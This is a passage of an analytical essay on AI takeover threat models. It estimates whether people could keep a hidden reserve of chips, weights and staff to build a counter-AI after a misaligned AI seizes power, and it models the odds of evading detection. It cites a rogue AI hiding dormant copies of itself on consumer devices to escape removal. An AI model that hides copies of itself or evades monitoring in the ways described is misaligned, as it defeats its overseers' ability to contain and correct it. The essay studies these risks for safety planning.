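The formula also leaves out several risks that make the attempt less attractive. If neither AI wins quickly, a war between them could kill many people, or they might make a deal at humanity's expense, although a trustworthy counter-AI would presumably refuse. The incumbent might also punish everyone for a failed attempt.

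The risk grows if several hidden groups are at work. When any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic group decides for everybody, a problem Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. If five groups each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a misaligned model safe, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one of them did so. Groups could normally reduce this risk by comparing their findings, but these groups might not know about one another.

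The group could accept more doubt about a counter-AI's aims if it were less capable. A saved model that searches for one flaw in the incumbent's software, for example, probably couldn't take over the world itself. A model strong enough to replace the incumbent would need much more testing, but building it would take a larger project, which would have less time before somebody noticed.

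## Preparing hidden reserves before control is lost

A project would spend less time in hiding if people had done the hardest parts before any AI took power. In most countries, anyone with enough money can still buy AI chips, download open-weight models and hire engineers. A government, company or private group could keep these resources in reserve and use them only after a takeover. The reserve would have to stay usable until then, whether that took one year or twenty. It would also have to stay hidden from an AI that could search records from every year before it took power.

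### Chips and power equipment

The 4,000 chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $125 million at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s. Epoch AI estimates that a chip in service lasts three to six years, so chips kept switched off and dry should last longer. Defence companies store chips for decades, because aircraft and missiles stay in use long after factories stop making their parts. But an AI server is much more complicated than a packaged chip, and there seems to be no published test of how well such a server starts up after years in storage.

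The equipment around the chips ages at different rates. A transformer can last thirty years or more, but lead-acid backup batteries last three to five years, and untreated diesel begins to deteriorate within about a year. Coolant, seals and some capacitors also degrade. Somebody therefore has to keep visiting the store to maintain it, and each visit could reveal the store.

Spare parts become the main limit once the servers are running. Nearly half of the 419 interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run came from faulty chips or their memory. At that rate, 4,000 chips would have about 650 such faults in two years. Restarting would fix some of these, but the reserve might still need one spare chip for every ten in use, plus fans, cables and power supplies. After a takeover, the group could get more parts only from the incumbent's factories or by stripping its own servers. A reasonable guess is that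 the chips would last five to ten years in storage, provided someone replaces the batteries and fuel.

### Copies of weights and data

Weights and data are much easier to keep, since both fit on a few hard drives. If each drive had a 10 percent chance of failing within five years, the chance of three separate copies all failing in that time would be 0.1 percent. Magnetic tape can last about thirty years.

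*The Closing Window* (2026) treats the same fact as a danger. It warns that governments might be unable to stop people from running a catastrophically dangerous model if its weights leaked, because frontier models are small enough to run on an unmonitored cluster. Even if only a few people had received the weights, verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult. An incumbent AI trying to collect every saved model would have the same problem.

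The files are useless without the right software, so the reserve needs drivers and training code that match its chips. It can't count on adding newer models later, because they may be designed for newer hardware. H100s, for example, lack circuits for the four-bit numbers that Nvidia's later chips can use. Even a perfectly preserved model could contain a flaw that someone introduced before the takeover.

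### People and procedures

Trained people are the hardest part of the reserve to keep. If a team of 30 loses 10 percent of its members each year, only about 18 of the original members remain after five years, and those who leave still know the secret. If the team replaces them, about 45 people would know it by then, for a combined total of nearly 190 person-years. If each person has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the secret each year, as assumed earlier, there is a 17 percent chance that somebody reveals the reserve within those five years. At 0.5 percent, the chance is 61 percent.

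The people who stay may forget how to do the work. The United States stopped making a secret warhead material called Fogbank around 1990 and needed it again in the 2000s. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the nuclear weapons agency had lost the knowledge to make Fogbank because it had kept few records and nearly all the experts had left. AI methods also change much faster than warhead production. Members who work at AI companies would stay up to date, but the incumbent would watch them first. Those who left the field early would attract less attention but gradually become less useful.

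The team also has to agree on when to open the reserve. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, as Bostrom pointed out, so members could disagree for years about whether a takeover had happened. Opening the reserve too early would expose it needlessly, and waiting too long would let the stock decay.

Fortune (2025) reported that Ilya Sutskever, while he was OpenAI's chief scientist, told his team about a planned bunker and said entering it would be optional. A shelter for scientists would protect their expertise, but it would also gather in one place the people an AI in power would most want to find.

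### How far a frozen reserve falls behind

Suppose someone sets aside 4,000 H100s and the best available methods at the end of 2026. In two years, the chips could complete 10²⁶ FLOP, a fiftieth of the 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP that Epoch AI's trend gives for the largest training run at the end of 2026. The table shows how much further the reserve falls behind if current growth continues and nobody updates the reserve.

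| What keeps improving outside | Growth per year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance for the same money | 1.35× | 1.35× | 2.5× | 4.5× |
| Training methods | 3× | 3× | 27× | 243× |
| Computing in the largest runs | 5× | 5× | 125× | 3,125× |
| Methods and computing together | 15× | 15× | 3,375× | 760,000× |
| Top score on the capabilities index | 14 points | 14 points | 42 points | 70 points |

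The five-year figures for computing are almost certainly too high. A run 3,125 times larger than 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 2.5 billion H100s for six months. They would draw 4 terawatts, more than all the world's power stations now produce on average. Newer chips would need less power, but growth would probably still have to slow before five years had passed. The three-year figures are more plausible, and even on those the reserve would be too far behind to compete in general ability. For comparison, 42 points is more than the gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

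Most of this gap comes from the stored methods going out of date and from the incumbent's ability to keep adding computing power. The chips account for little of it. Methods and weights are the cheapest things to update, since a new open-weight model requires only one more hard drive. With an update every three months, the saved model would never be more than about 4 points behind the best open-weight model available. But if each update had a 1 percent chance of exposing the store, twenty updates over five years would carry an 18 percent risk of exposure, compared with 5 percent for yearly updates.

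A frozen reserve loses less value if the group wants it for a task of fixed difficulty, such as finding a certain kind of flaw in a program. However, the incumbent may have removed the flaw by the time the group uses the reserve.

### Secret reserves during the Cold War

Governments have kept costly reserves secret for decades, although usually from their own citizens rather than from someone searching for them.

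| Reserve | Purpose | Years of secrecy | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenbrier bunker, West Virginia | Shelter for the US Congress | 1958 to 1992 | An anonymous tip to a journalist |
| Gladio, Italy | Resistance to a Soviet occupation | 1950s to 1990 | A magistrate's inquiry into a bombing |
| P-26, Switzerland | Resistance to an occupation | About 1979 to 1990 | A parliamentary inquiry into secret files |
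| Replacement banknotes, West Germany | Defence against forged currency | 1960s to at least 1988 | The central bank confirmed it after destroying the notes |

The Greenbrier bunker, built under a luxury hotel, cost $14 million, according to Deseret News' *U.S. maintains secret bunker for top officials*. That is roughly $150 million in today's money, or the price of slightly more than 4,000 H100s. The Federation of American Scientists says the bunker took two and a half years and 50,000 tons of concrete to build.

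Nearby residents suspected within weeks that the new wing was more than a hotel extension. Smithsonian magazine's *The Town That Kept Its Nuclear Bunker a Secret for Three Decades* reports that they saw an enormous hole, guards, huge steel doors and a delivery of 110 urinals. They kept quiet out of patriotism and because the hotel was the area's largest employer. Most wrongly thought the bunker was for the president. Government staff maintained it for thirty years while posing as television technicians from Forsythe Associates. WBEZ's *The Secret Bunker Congress Never Used* says the staff had to keep it constantly ready.

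The hotel's historian noticed that the three-storey wing had taken three years to build, and that the television technicians were contractors while everyone else was an employee. An AI could find such inconsistencies in building and payroll records. The bunker's official secrecy ended when the Washington Times and the Washington Post published the story in May 1992. The tipster seems to have been a federal employee who objected to paying for a bunker after the Cold War. The people keeping a reserve secret may therefore stop being loyal to it once its purpose seems out of date.

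The stay-behind networks were closer to what the group would need, because they combined hidden supplies with trained people. Western intelligence agencies set them up across Europe to fight on after a Soviet invasion. In 1972, Italian police found an arms cache near Trieste that belonged to the country's network, Gladio. The magistrate Felice Casson later uncovered the network while investigating a car bomb that had killed three police officers that year, and the inquiry exposed 622 members. A month after the Italian revelations, a Swiss commission disclosed Switzerland's network, P-26. Lawmakers had created the commission after learning that the federal police kept files on 900,000 people, so an inquiry that began over another matter exposed the network.

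West Germany kept a reserve of emergency currency secret, unlike most strategic stockpiles, such as the US oil reserve. The central bank feared that the Eastern bloc would flood the country with forged notes. Börsen-Zeitung reports that planning began in 1959 and that printing continued from 1963 to 1974. About 15 billion marks lay in a bunker at Cochem, under what The Local's *Secret Bundesbank bunker opens to public* (2010) describes as a training and recreation centre. A worker quoted in HOCHTIEF's *A treasure of billions in an earth bunker* says that he and about 30 colleagues knew only that they were building a bunker. Even the police who answered its alarms did not know what was inside, according to DW's *The (formerly) stashed billions of the Bundesbank*. The reserve probably stayed secret because banknotes need almost no maintenance and only a few bank employees could enter the vault.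 A store of AI model weights could be run in much the same way, unlike one of servers and engineers.

These exposures don't show what Soviet intelligence knew, because an enemy can have a reserve on its target list even if the reserve stays out of the newspapers for thirty years.

### An AI that has already read the plans

Building a reserve early avoids live surveillance by the incumbent, but not later investigation. Buying 4,000 chips leaves records on the computers of a manufacturer, a server builder, a bank and a shipping company, and the organisers leave more when they exchange messages and write procedures. An incumbent would inherit whichever of these records survived and could search them in its first weeks in power. The Americans caught Klaus Fuchs in a similar way, by deciphering five-year-old messages.

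The incumbent's predecessors may also have taken part in the planning. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) states in its acknowledgements that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini drafted the first version of its summary. This did no harm, since RAND published the paper, but it shows how routinely people now use AI even for work on how to fight it. People organising a secret reserve would have to avoid such help for years, in their offices, banks and email programs as well as in their own writing, because an assistant that summarised even one meeting could leave a record.

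The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) that researchers should keep defensive methods confidential, because a rogue AI could read everything on the internet and design attacks to get around them. But confidentiality protects a method only from outsiders, and an AI that had worked inside the organisation would already know it.

A reserve that nobody planned would be safer from this kind of search. Thousands of people have downloaded open-weight models for ordinary reasons, and many universities own a few older servers. Because no message identifies these as a reserve, an incumbent would have to collect all of them to be sure it had eliminated the threat. It could probably find most of the servers through sales records, but it would be unlikely to find every hard drive that holds a model. An unplanned reserve would lack things such as matching parts,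 trained staff and an agreed time to act. Planning provides these but also creates evidence that could expose the project.

### What researchers have proposed

Vermeer assesses three ways for the United States to fight a rogue AI that is spreading around the world. One is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. A metal-clad building without windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while power grids failed. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack.

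Another option is to shut down the internet. The US might be able to disable the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since American organisations run most of them, but a capable AI could use the addresses directly. Physically disconnecting everything would be impossible in the time available, because there are more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables.

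The remaining option is specialised "tool AI", which Vermeer considers relatively more promising but highly speculative. One version, "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. The other, a "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue AI and delete it. A hunter under tight human control might be too constrained to win, while a freer one might itself escape control. Vermeer suggests that the hunter could make up for its constraints by using whole data centres while the rogue AI had to run on whatever machines it could find. After a takeover, the rogue AI would have that advantage, because it would control the data centres and the hunter would have only the few chips its makers had hidden.

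All three options assume that people still control warheads, networks or large computers, so they are ways to prevent a takeover rather than undo one. Vermeer concludes that none is likely to be reliable and that governments need to plan together before a crisis.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. In the first case, people contain the AI by cutting off its computing, networks, robots, factories or power. They then remove it completely before restoring services, because it could have hidden dormant copies of itself on consumer devices and programmed them to restart once the emergency measures ended. Such a copy is the AI's equivalent of a hidden human reserve, but it would be much easier to keep, since software needs no food and doesn't reveal secrets in conversation.

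Gruetzemacher offers no recovery plan for the impossible cases, but proposes making them less likely in advance, for example by requiring robots to obtain regular authorisation from human-controlled equipment and fitting power stations with physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack can bypass. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* doubts that such protection would be ready in time. Responding to an earlier RAND paper, it points out that security reviews may take years and that Stuxnet has already defeated an air gap. A world under an incumbent AI would usually count as one of the impossible cases, so even the literature on recovery mostly does not cover what people could do once an AI is in power.

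Bengio's "Plan B" comes closest to a standing reserve. It calls for independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly by governments, to build safe AIs that could defend people against a rogue one. If one laboratory lost control of its system, the others would have AIs of at least equal ability. They would keep working at the frontier, so their AIs would not become outdated. But the laboratories would be large and well known, so an AI seizing power would probably attack them first.

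### Whether any such programme exists

No government appears to have announced a reserve for building a counter-AI after a takeover. The available evidence suggests that governments have not prepared even for milder emergencies. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four exercises in which current and former US officials and policy analysts responded to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted secure communications, backup systems and a plan to find and shut down compromised machines. They said the United States had neither thought through such a plan nor built the capabilities for it.

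Gruetzemacher adds that no state has acted on research into feeding people after a global catastrophe, and doubts that official plans would work in a nationwide crisis. Another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), would make the American AI industry more resilient, but mainly against hostile states.

A secret programme could exist without leaving any public evidence, as the Greenbrier bunker did for three decades. Weapons laboratories also have powerful computers on isolated networks, and these computers could serve as a reserve for a short time. But the laboratories' locations are public, and an incumbent AI would presumably secure them early.

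### Who could authorise and inspect it

Thieves could take the weights from a secret reserve and run them without safeguards. The simplest precaution is to store only models that anyone can already download, since stealing those adds little danger. But this would rule out the unreleased models with the best chance against an AI already in power.

The people in charge of the reserve could also use it to seize power. Bengio warns that a few individuals controlling superhuman AI would have more power than anyone in history. The stay-behind networks give some reason to worry, because five Swiss members of parliament had agreed, without any mandate from parliament, to advise P-26 during an occupation. A store of sixteen chips is too small to threaten a functioning state, but a reserve large enough to overthrow an incumbent AI might also be able to overthrow an elected government.

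Requiring several people to agree before anyone opens the reserve would reduce this risk but make a leak more likely. Suppose an AI or a conspirator has a 20 percent chance of winning over any one keyholder. If three must agree, the chance of winning over all three is 0.8 percent, but the chance of winning over at least one is 49 percent, and that person could reveal where the reserve is.

A secret reserve would also conflict with any treaty that limits AI. To inspectors, a hidden stock of 4,000 chips would look like the cheating the treaty is meant to prevent. The Institute for Progress wants intelligence agencies to develop their own ways of monitoring AI computing, which would make such a stock more likely to be discovered. If it were, other countries might build secret stocks of their own or abandon the treaty.

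The harm could easily exceed the benefit. In an invented example, the chance of a takeover is 10 percent and the reserve would rescue people from 2 percent of takeovers, which lowers the overall chance of lasting AI rule by 0.2 percentage points. If damage to the treaty raised the chance of a takeover to 10.3 percent, the reserve would make people less safe.

Supporters of a hidden reserve could answer that governments should declare it to inspectors and let several countries hold the keys. This would make it compatible with a treaty and harder to misuse, but the inspectors' files would contain its location. The Greenbrier was a compromise, since only a few officials and the top leaders of Congress were supposed to know about it. A legislature could similarly let a small committee approve an AI reserve and keep the records only on paper. Voters would have to trust a programme they had never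 heard of, and each new committee member would add to the risk of a leak.

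## Estimating the chance that the whole project succeeds

A group might hide its chips well, choose a good building and still fail because one member talked. Estimating the whole project's chance of success therefore means combining the separate risks.

### Adding the detection rates

Suppose the incumbent could discover the project through its chips, its site, its people or its communications, and that each has its own detection rate per year. If they are independent, the rates add up to a total, h. In any short time dt the incumbent has a chance of h × dt of finding the project. Multiplying together the chances of getting through every such moment gives

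chance of staying hidden for T years = e^(−hT).

Because h is a yearly rate and not a probability, it can be greater than 1. At h = 3, the average project lasts four months. The 5 percent a month used earlier corresponds to an h of about 0.6.

| Detection rate per year (h) | Hidden for 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 0.3 | 86% | 74% | 55% | 41% |
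| 1 | 61% | 37% | 14% | 5% |
| 3 | 22% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

Three years is a reasonable length for a project that trains a large model, with two years for the training run and one for preparation, further training and testing.

The project's chance of staying hidden depends most on the largest source of detection risk. If people add 0.4 a year to the rate of detection and everything else adds 0.2, the project has a 17 percent chance of lasting three years. Hiding the chips, the site and the communications perfectly would raise that only to 30 percent.

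The group also needs a capable and trustworthy system. Suppose half of finished systems are capable enough to matter, and 70 percent of those are trustworthy. The chance of success is then 0.35 times the chance of staying hidden. That gives 14 percent at h = 0.3, 1.7 percent at h = 1 and 0.004 percent at h = 3. At h = 0.3, the group also has a 6 percent chance of finishing a capable but misaligned AI.

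### Why the rates are not constant

The rates don't all apply for the full three years. For example, a building gives off heat only while the chips are running. *Timely exposure of a secret project*, by Hermans, Hamers and colleagues, describes a game between someone carrying out a secret project and a defender who chooses which of its activities to watch. In this game, the project's best schedule is to start each activity as late as possible, whatever the defender does, because that shortens the exposure. Late starts would help less against an incumbent that keeps years of recordings, and they leave no slack to absorb delays.

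A bigger problem for the group is that clues reinforce one another. Suppose one building in a million hides the project, and the incumbent has three independent clues, each a hundred times as common at a hidden site as at other buildings. A building with two of the clues has about a 1 percent chance of being the site, and a building with all three has about a 50 percent chance. Adding up rates measured one source at a time therefore makes the project look safer than it is.

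Combining clues also reduces false alarms. A post by Naci, *a system overview for near term low trust ии compute*, argues that random checks take few resources because they need to catch a cheat only once. A commenter objects that this works only if a flag means cheating. An incumbent willing to raid innocent businesses would care less whether a flag was correct.

The rates would also rise as the incumbent improved. If h starts at 0.3 and doubles every year, the total over three years is 0.3 × (2³ − 1) / ln 2, or about 3. The chance of staying hidden for all three years is then 5 percent, compared with 41 percent if h stayed at 0.3. This is about the same chance as if h had been 1 throughout.

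Uncertainty about h makes the project more likely to survive than the average value of h implies. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.1 or 3, depending on whether the incumbent has thought to look for this kind of project. The average rate of 1.55 would give a 1 percent chance of lasting three years, but the actual chance is 37 percent, because half the time h is only 0.1. A group that survived its first year could be about 95 percent confident that its rate was the low one, unless the incumbent had found the project and was secretly watching it.

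### Several projects at once

If ten groups worked separately and each had a 1.7 percent chance of success, there would be a 16 percent chance that at least one succeeded. This assumes that discovering one group tells the incumbent nothing about the others. Suppose instead that each discovery has a chance c of exposing all the remaining projects. With n projects, the expected number that finish undetected is

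n × e^(−hT) × [1 − c × (1 − e^(−hT))]^(n−1).

For h = 1 and three years, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that one discovery exposes the rest | 1 project | 2 projects | 5 projects | 10 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

At 10 percent, extra projects stop helping after about the tenth, but at 50 percent, a second project adds almost nothing and ten are far worse than one.

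Groups that shared a supplier, a courier or a set of instructions would probably be near the bottom of the table. Groups that had never heard of one another would do better, but they would not be fully independent, because an incumbent that found one hidden training site in a cold store would presumably inspect other cold stores. Adding more groups would also raise the risk that one of them released a misaligned AI.

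### The AI 2040 estimates

The most detailed published forecast of a hidden AI project comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In this scenario, the United States and China sign a treaty to slow AI development and move their chips into data centres that both sides can inspect. The forecasters then ask what China could achieve if it cheated by hiding some chips.

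They estimate that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent (an 80 percent range) of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. At one stage their median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. That is more than twice what Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. In the branch of the scenario where China goes ahead, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, with around half used for AI research, so the open projects have about 200 times as much computing as the secret one.

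This shortage is the main reason the forecasters expect the secret project to fail. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, write that about 99 percent of AI computing is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects. Astral Codex Ten reports that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. At a detection rate of 0.3 a year, a project has a 5 percent chance of going undetected for ten years.

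To succeed, the secret project has to stay hidden and progress fast enough. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10 percent in this branch and concludes that China would do better not to try. One reader replied that China might try anyway, since signing the deal would slow the Americans even if the secret project failed. That is a good reason to expect cheating, but it doesn't make the project more likely to succeed.

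One comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that AI chips may mostly break after about five years, which would badly hurt a project that couldn't replace them. If chips lasted five years on average and failed at a constant rate, only 14 percent would still work after ten. The commenter proposed destroying the chip factories, and thought spies would then have a better than 70 percent chance of uncovering any secret project. One of the scenario's authors replied that 100,000 hidden chips give little advantage while everyone else keeps building, but might give a large one if everyone else has stopped.

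The forecasters had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and they say that substantial uncertainty remains and that more work could greatly improve the analysis. They are more confident about the later years, when they expect lie detectors and better chip monitoring to rule out a secret project.

People hiding from an incumbent AI would be worse off than China in almost every respect. China has a state to protect its sites and at least a hundred times as many chips as a 4,000-chip project. China's rivals have also agreed to slow down, while an incumbent would have no reason to. The hidden group's one advantage is that its AI might have to exploit only one weakness, whereas China's project has to overtake the rest of the world.

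### A model of nuclear concealment

Allison and Herzog modelled a contest between governments hiding nuclear weapons work and the agencies looking for it, with technology improving on both sides. Each side has a score for its abilities. The hiders start at 20 and the searchers at 50, and the gap is the hiders' score minus the searchers'. The chance that the searchers find a programme is

0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap)).

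At the starting gap of −30, discovery is almost certain. At a gap of zero, the chance of discovery is 55 percent, and it never falls below 10 percent no matter how good the hiders become.

The hiders' score rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, because companies keep improving general-purpose AI for commercial reasons and anyone can then use it for secret work. The searchers' score rises in steps, by 5 points after three years and 4 more after seven. In a version with heavy early investment, it rises by 12, 10 and 10 points after one, three and six years, and the searchers' methods also become more precise. Governments start secret programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, which in some versions rises to as much as 0.2 when hiding becomes easy.

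The results are the chance that at least one nuclear programme anywhere goes undetected within ten years:

| Hiders' abilities first double in | Ordinary detection | Heavy investment in detection | Ordinary detection, more attempts | Heavy investment, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

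Better detection works very well against hiders who improve slowly but barely works against those who improve fastest. When hiders improve quickly, upgrading detection two years sooner helps more than doubling the size of the upgrade.

These percentages include the chance that nobody starts a programme, so they are not a single programme's chance of staying hidden. In the model, a rate of 0.05 attempts a year gives an expected 0.5 attempts per decade. Dividing the expected number of undetected attempts by 0.5 gives an average chance of evasion of 34, 52 and 81 percent in the three cases with ordinary detection.

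The numbers are no more reliable than the invented scores behind them. Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast. They support their attempt rate partly by counting discovered programmes, which leaves out any that weren't discovered. One of their sensitivity results also looks wrong. They report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent halves the risk in the fastest cases, but their own formula gives a cut of only about 6 percent.

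Allison and Herzog exclude autonomous superintelligence, and an incumbent AI would reverse their main assumption, which is that AI helps the hiders first because governments are slow to adopt it. Here the searcher is the AI, and the people hiding from it may have nothing better than an old saved model. If the hiders stayed at 20 and the searcher at 50, the formula would give a hidden project about one chance in 180,000.

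The scores have no real units, so that figure measures nothing, but the shape of the formula is informative. Moving the gap from −5 to +5 raises the chance of evasion from 11 to 79 percent, while moving the gap from −30 to −20 leaves the chance close to zero. Better hiding would help the group a lot if the group and the incumbent were nearly matched, but very little if the incumbent were far ahead.

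### Estimates for each level of surveillance

The next table applies the first formula to three projects under remote surveillance. The rates are guesses based on the earlier findings, and they assume each person has a 0.5 percent chance per year of giving the project away. The 4,000-chip site has about an even chance of escaping notice over two years, which corresponds to a detection rate of 0.35 a year.

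| Project | People | Chips | Site | Communications | Total per year | Length | Stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved model on 16 chips | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1 year | 90% |
| Post-training on 400 chips | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 2 years | 45% |
| Training on 4,000 chips | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 3 years | 0.8% |

The last figure depends mostly on the 200 people involved. If each person's yearly risk were only 0.1 percent, the large project would have about a 9 percent chance of staying hidden.

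Suppose intrusive surveillance makes every rate five times as high, because the incumbent can enter buildings and question people. The small project then has a 61 percent chance of staying hidden, the middle one 2 percent, and the large one practically none. If embedded surveillance makes the rates thirty times as high, the small project has a 5 percent chance and the other two have almost no chance.

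Under embedded surveillance, the chips could expose the project. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* describes a program that identifies training from readings chips already report, such as their power use, without seeing the model or its data. The program was right 98.2 percent of the time overall, but its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent against determined attempts to evade it. An incumbent that had designed the chips could collect much more data.

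The small project, running a saved model, looks best at every level, but the model may be too weak to achieve anything. If the 4,000-chip project has a 35 percent chance of producing a system that works and can be trusted, its overall chance of success under remote surveillance is about 0.3 percent. Running a saved model is therefore the better choice if that model has more than about a 0.3 percent chance of being both useful and trustworthy. Training a large model makes sense only if the group is almost certain that nothing smaller would work.

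### Early and late incumbents

An AI that took power last month would be much easier to hide from than one that had ruled for ten years. The newer AI might still need human workers, its cameras and records would have gaps, and it would not yet have learned what normal activity looked like in every building. Saved models would be only months behind the best ones that companies had released, and most of the world's chips would be fairly new.

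Waiting could greatly reduce the chance of staying hidden. Suppose the 400-chip project faces a detection rate of 0.4 a year on the day of the takeover, and that the rate doubles every year. A group that starts immediately has an 18 percent chance of staying hidden for two years. The chance falls to 3 percent if the group starts a year later, and to about one in a million if it starts three years later.

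Control of the chip factories would give a late incumbent a further advantage. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if a treaty stops all unmonitored chips at the source, inspectors need to search for hidden facilities only once, when the treaty begins. An incumbent that controlled the factories could likewise search for a fixed stock of chips, which would shrink as chips failed. The group's earlier work would also lose value. Parshall aims for inspectors to find a secret run within two years because the progress that limits the useful length of a run also makes its results obsolete.

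An early incumbent might be more dangerous in one way, because it could make up for poor surveillance with force, seizing or destroying every large data centre before checking who was using it. There may not be many. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, although this covers only buildings that someone has labelled as data centres. A group with sixteen chips in an office would probably survive this, but it might lose its electricity if the incumbent attacked the power grid.

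The chance of success also depends on when the takeover happens. A takeover after several more years of AI progress would leave people with better saved models and more chips, but the AI in power would probably be more capable too.

### The case for optimism

A group has the best chance if it starts early, needs only a small model and faces an incumbent that is looking for something else. At the rates above, a group that uses sixteen chips for six months under remote surveillance has a 95 percent chance of staying hidden. An incumbent that concentrated on large data centres might never notice such a group. Many people already have saved models, so several groups could start without contacting one another, and finding one would reveal little about the rest.

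Better training methods could make a small project much more powerful. If they kept improving threefold a year, then in a little over four years a training run that now takes 4,000 chips would take 40. Astral Codex Ten predicts that treaties will fail once a dangerous AI can be trained on the kind of hardware a university owns, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably discover a learning method that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware.

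The human brain is some evidence that training an AI may not always require as much computation as it does today. A common estimate is that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, though the true figure could be a hundred times higher or lower. Over 25 years that adds up to 8 × 10²³ operations, which 32 H100s could perform in two years. The comparison leaves out everything evolution did to prepare the brain for learning, and nobody knows how to train an AI that efficiently.

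New hardware could have a similar effect. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog predicts that computers that use analogue physical processes will start to spread between 2030 and 2035, and could eventually run today's best models on about 20 watts. The incumbent couldn't detect a site using such computers by its power use. However, the forecast is speculative, and people would have to own the machines before the takeover, since the incumbent would control the factories afterwards.

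### The case against

More efficient methods would help the incumbent too. If training took a hundredth of the computing, a hidden group could do with 40 chips what takes 4,000 today, but an incumbent with millions of chips could train a far more capable AI. The group might also struggle to find the new methods. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement estimates that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing, which a hidden group wouldn't have.

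The group can't reliably plan around the incumbent's blind spots because it can't tell where they are. It would not know whether its detection rate was 0.1 or 3, and months without an inspection could mean either that the incumbent had noticed nothing or that it was waiting for the project to reveal more people. The incumbent may also close a blind spot once it catches the first group that relied on it. And it could stop the project without finding it, by confiscating every AI chip it could trace, rationing electricity or killing the people it considered capable of building a rival.

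The requirements for a large project are especially hard to meet. To have even a 10 percent chance of overall success, the 4,000-chip project would need a total detection rate of no more than about 0.4 a year. Even if its chips, building and communications carried no risk, each of its 200 people could have at most a 0.2 percent chance per year of exposing it. Careless talk on the Manhattan Project was two to three times as common as that, and its workers did not face an AI that could listen to all of them at once.
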